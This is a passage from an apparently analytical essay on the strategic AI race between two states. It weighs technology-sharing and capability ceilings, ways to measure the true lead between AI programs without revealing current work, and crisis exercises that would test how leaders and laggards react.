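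Sharing technology can also work when a promise of regular payments would not. A leader that only sent money could stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race, but a laggard that keeps receiving technology can still resume it, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. But the laggard gets the best terms by looking like a serious competitor, which discourages it from admitting how far behind it is.

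Combining compensation with an early ceiling looks most promising because it changes what the two states want as well as what they know. Bands and simultaneous exchange could then make compliance easier to check. But the leader would have to accept a real loss, which it is most likely to do if it fears an attack or an accident more than it values its lead.

### Measuring the lead and its effects

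Governments could measure the true gap between their AI programs without revealing current work. Each developer would record a dated digital fingerprint of every major model when training ended, then disclose the model's capabilities a year later. Analysts could then calculate the actual gap and compare it with the one they had estimated from public releases. If the two usually differed by less than a month, public models would be a good guide to the gap. If they differed by six months, neither government should rely on public models when deciding whether to attack or slow down.

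Researchers could also use these records to help estimate how decisive the race is, by checking how often a developer with a three-month lead was still ahead a year later. If it was still ahead nine times out of ten, publishing the gap might encourage close rivals to neglect safety. If it was ahead only slightly more than half the time, luck would matter more, and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues would support openness.

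Crisis exercises could test the reactions that the models leave out. Researchers could tell some teams playing the laggard that the leader was 6 months from the threshold, and tell others nothing. If the informed teams attacked much more often, a leader would be right to seek a ceiling or a compensation agreement before disclosing its position. Researchers could also tell teams playing the leader that the laggard was 14 months from the threshold, and record how many used the extra time for safety. If nearly all of them continued at full speed, a laggard would have little reason to admit it was behind.
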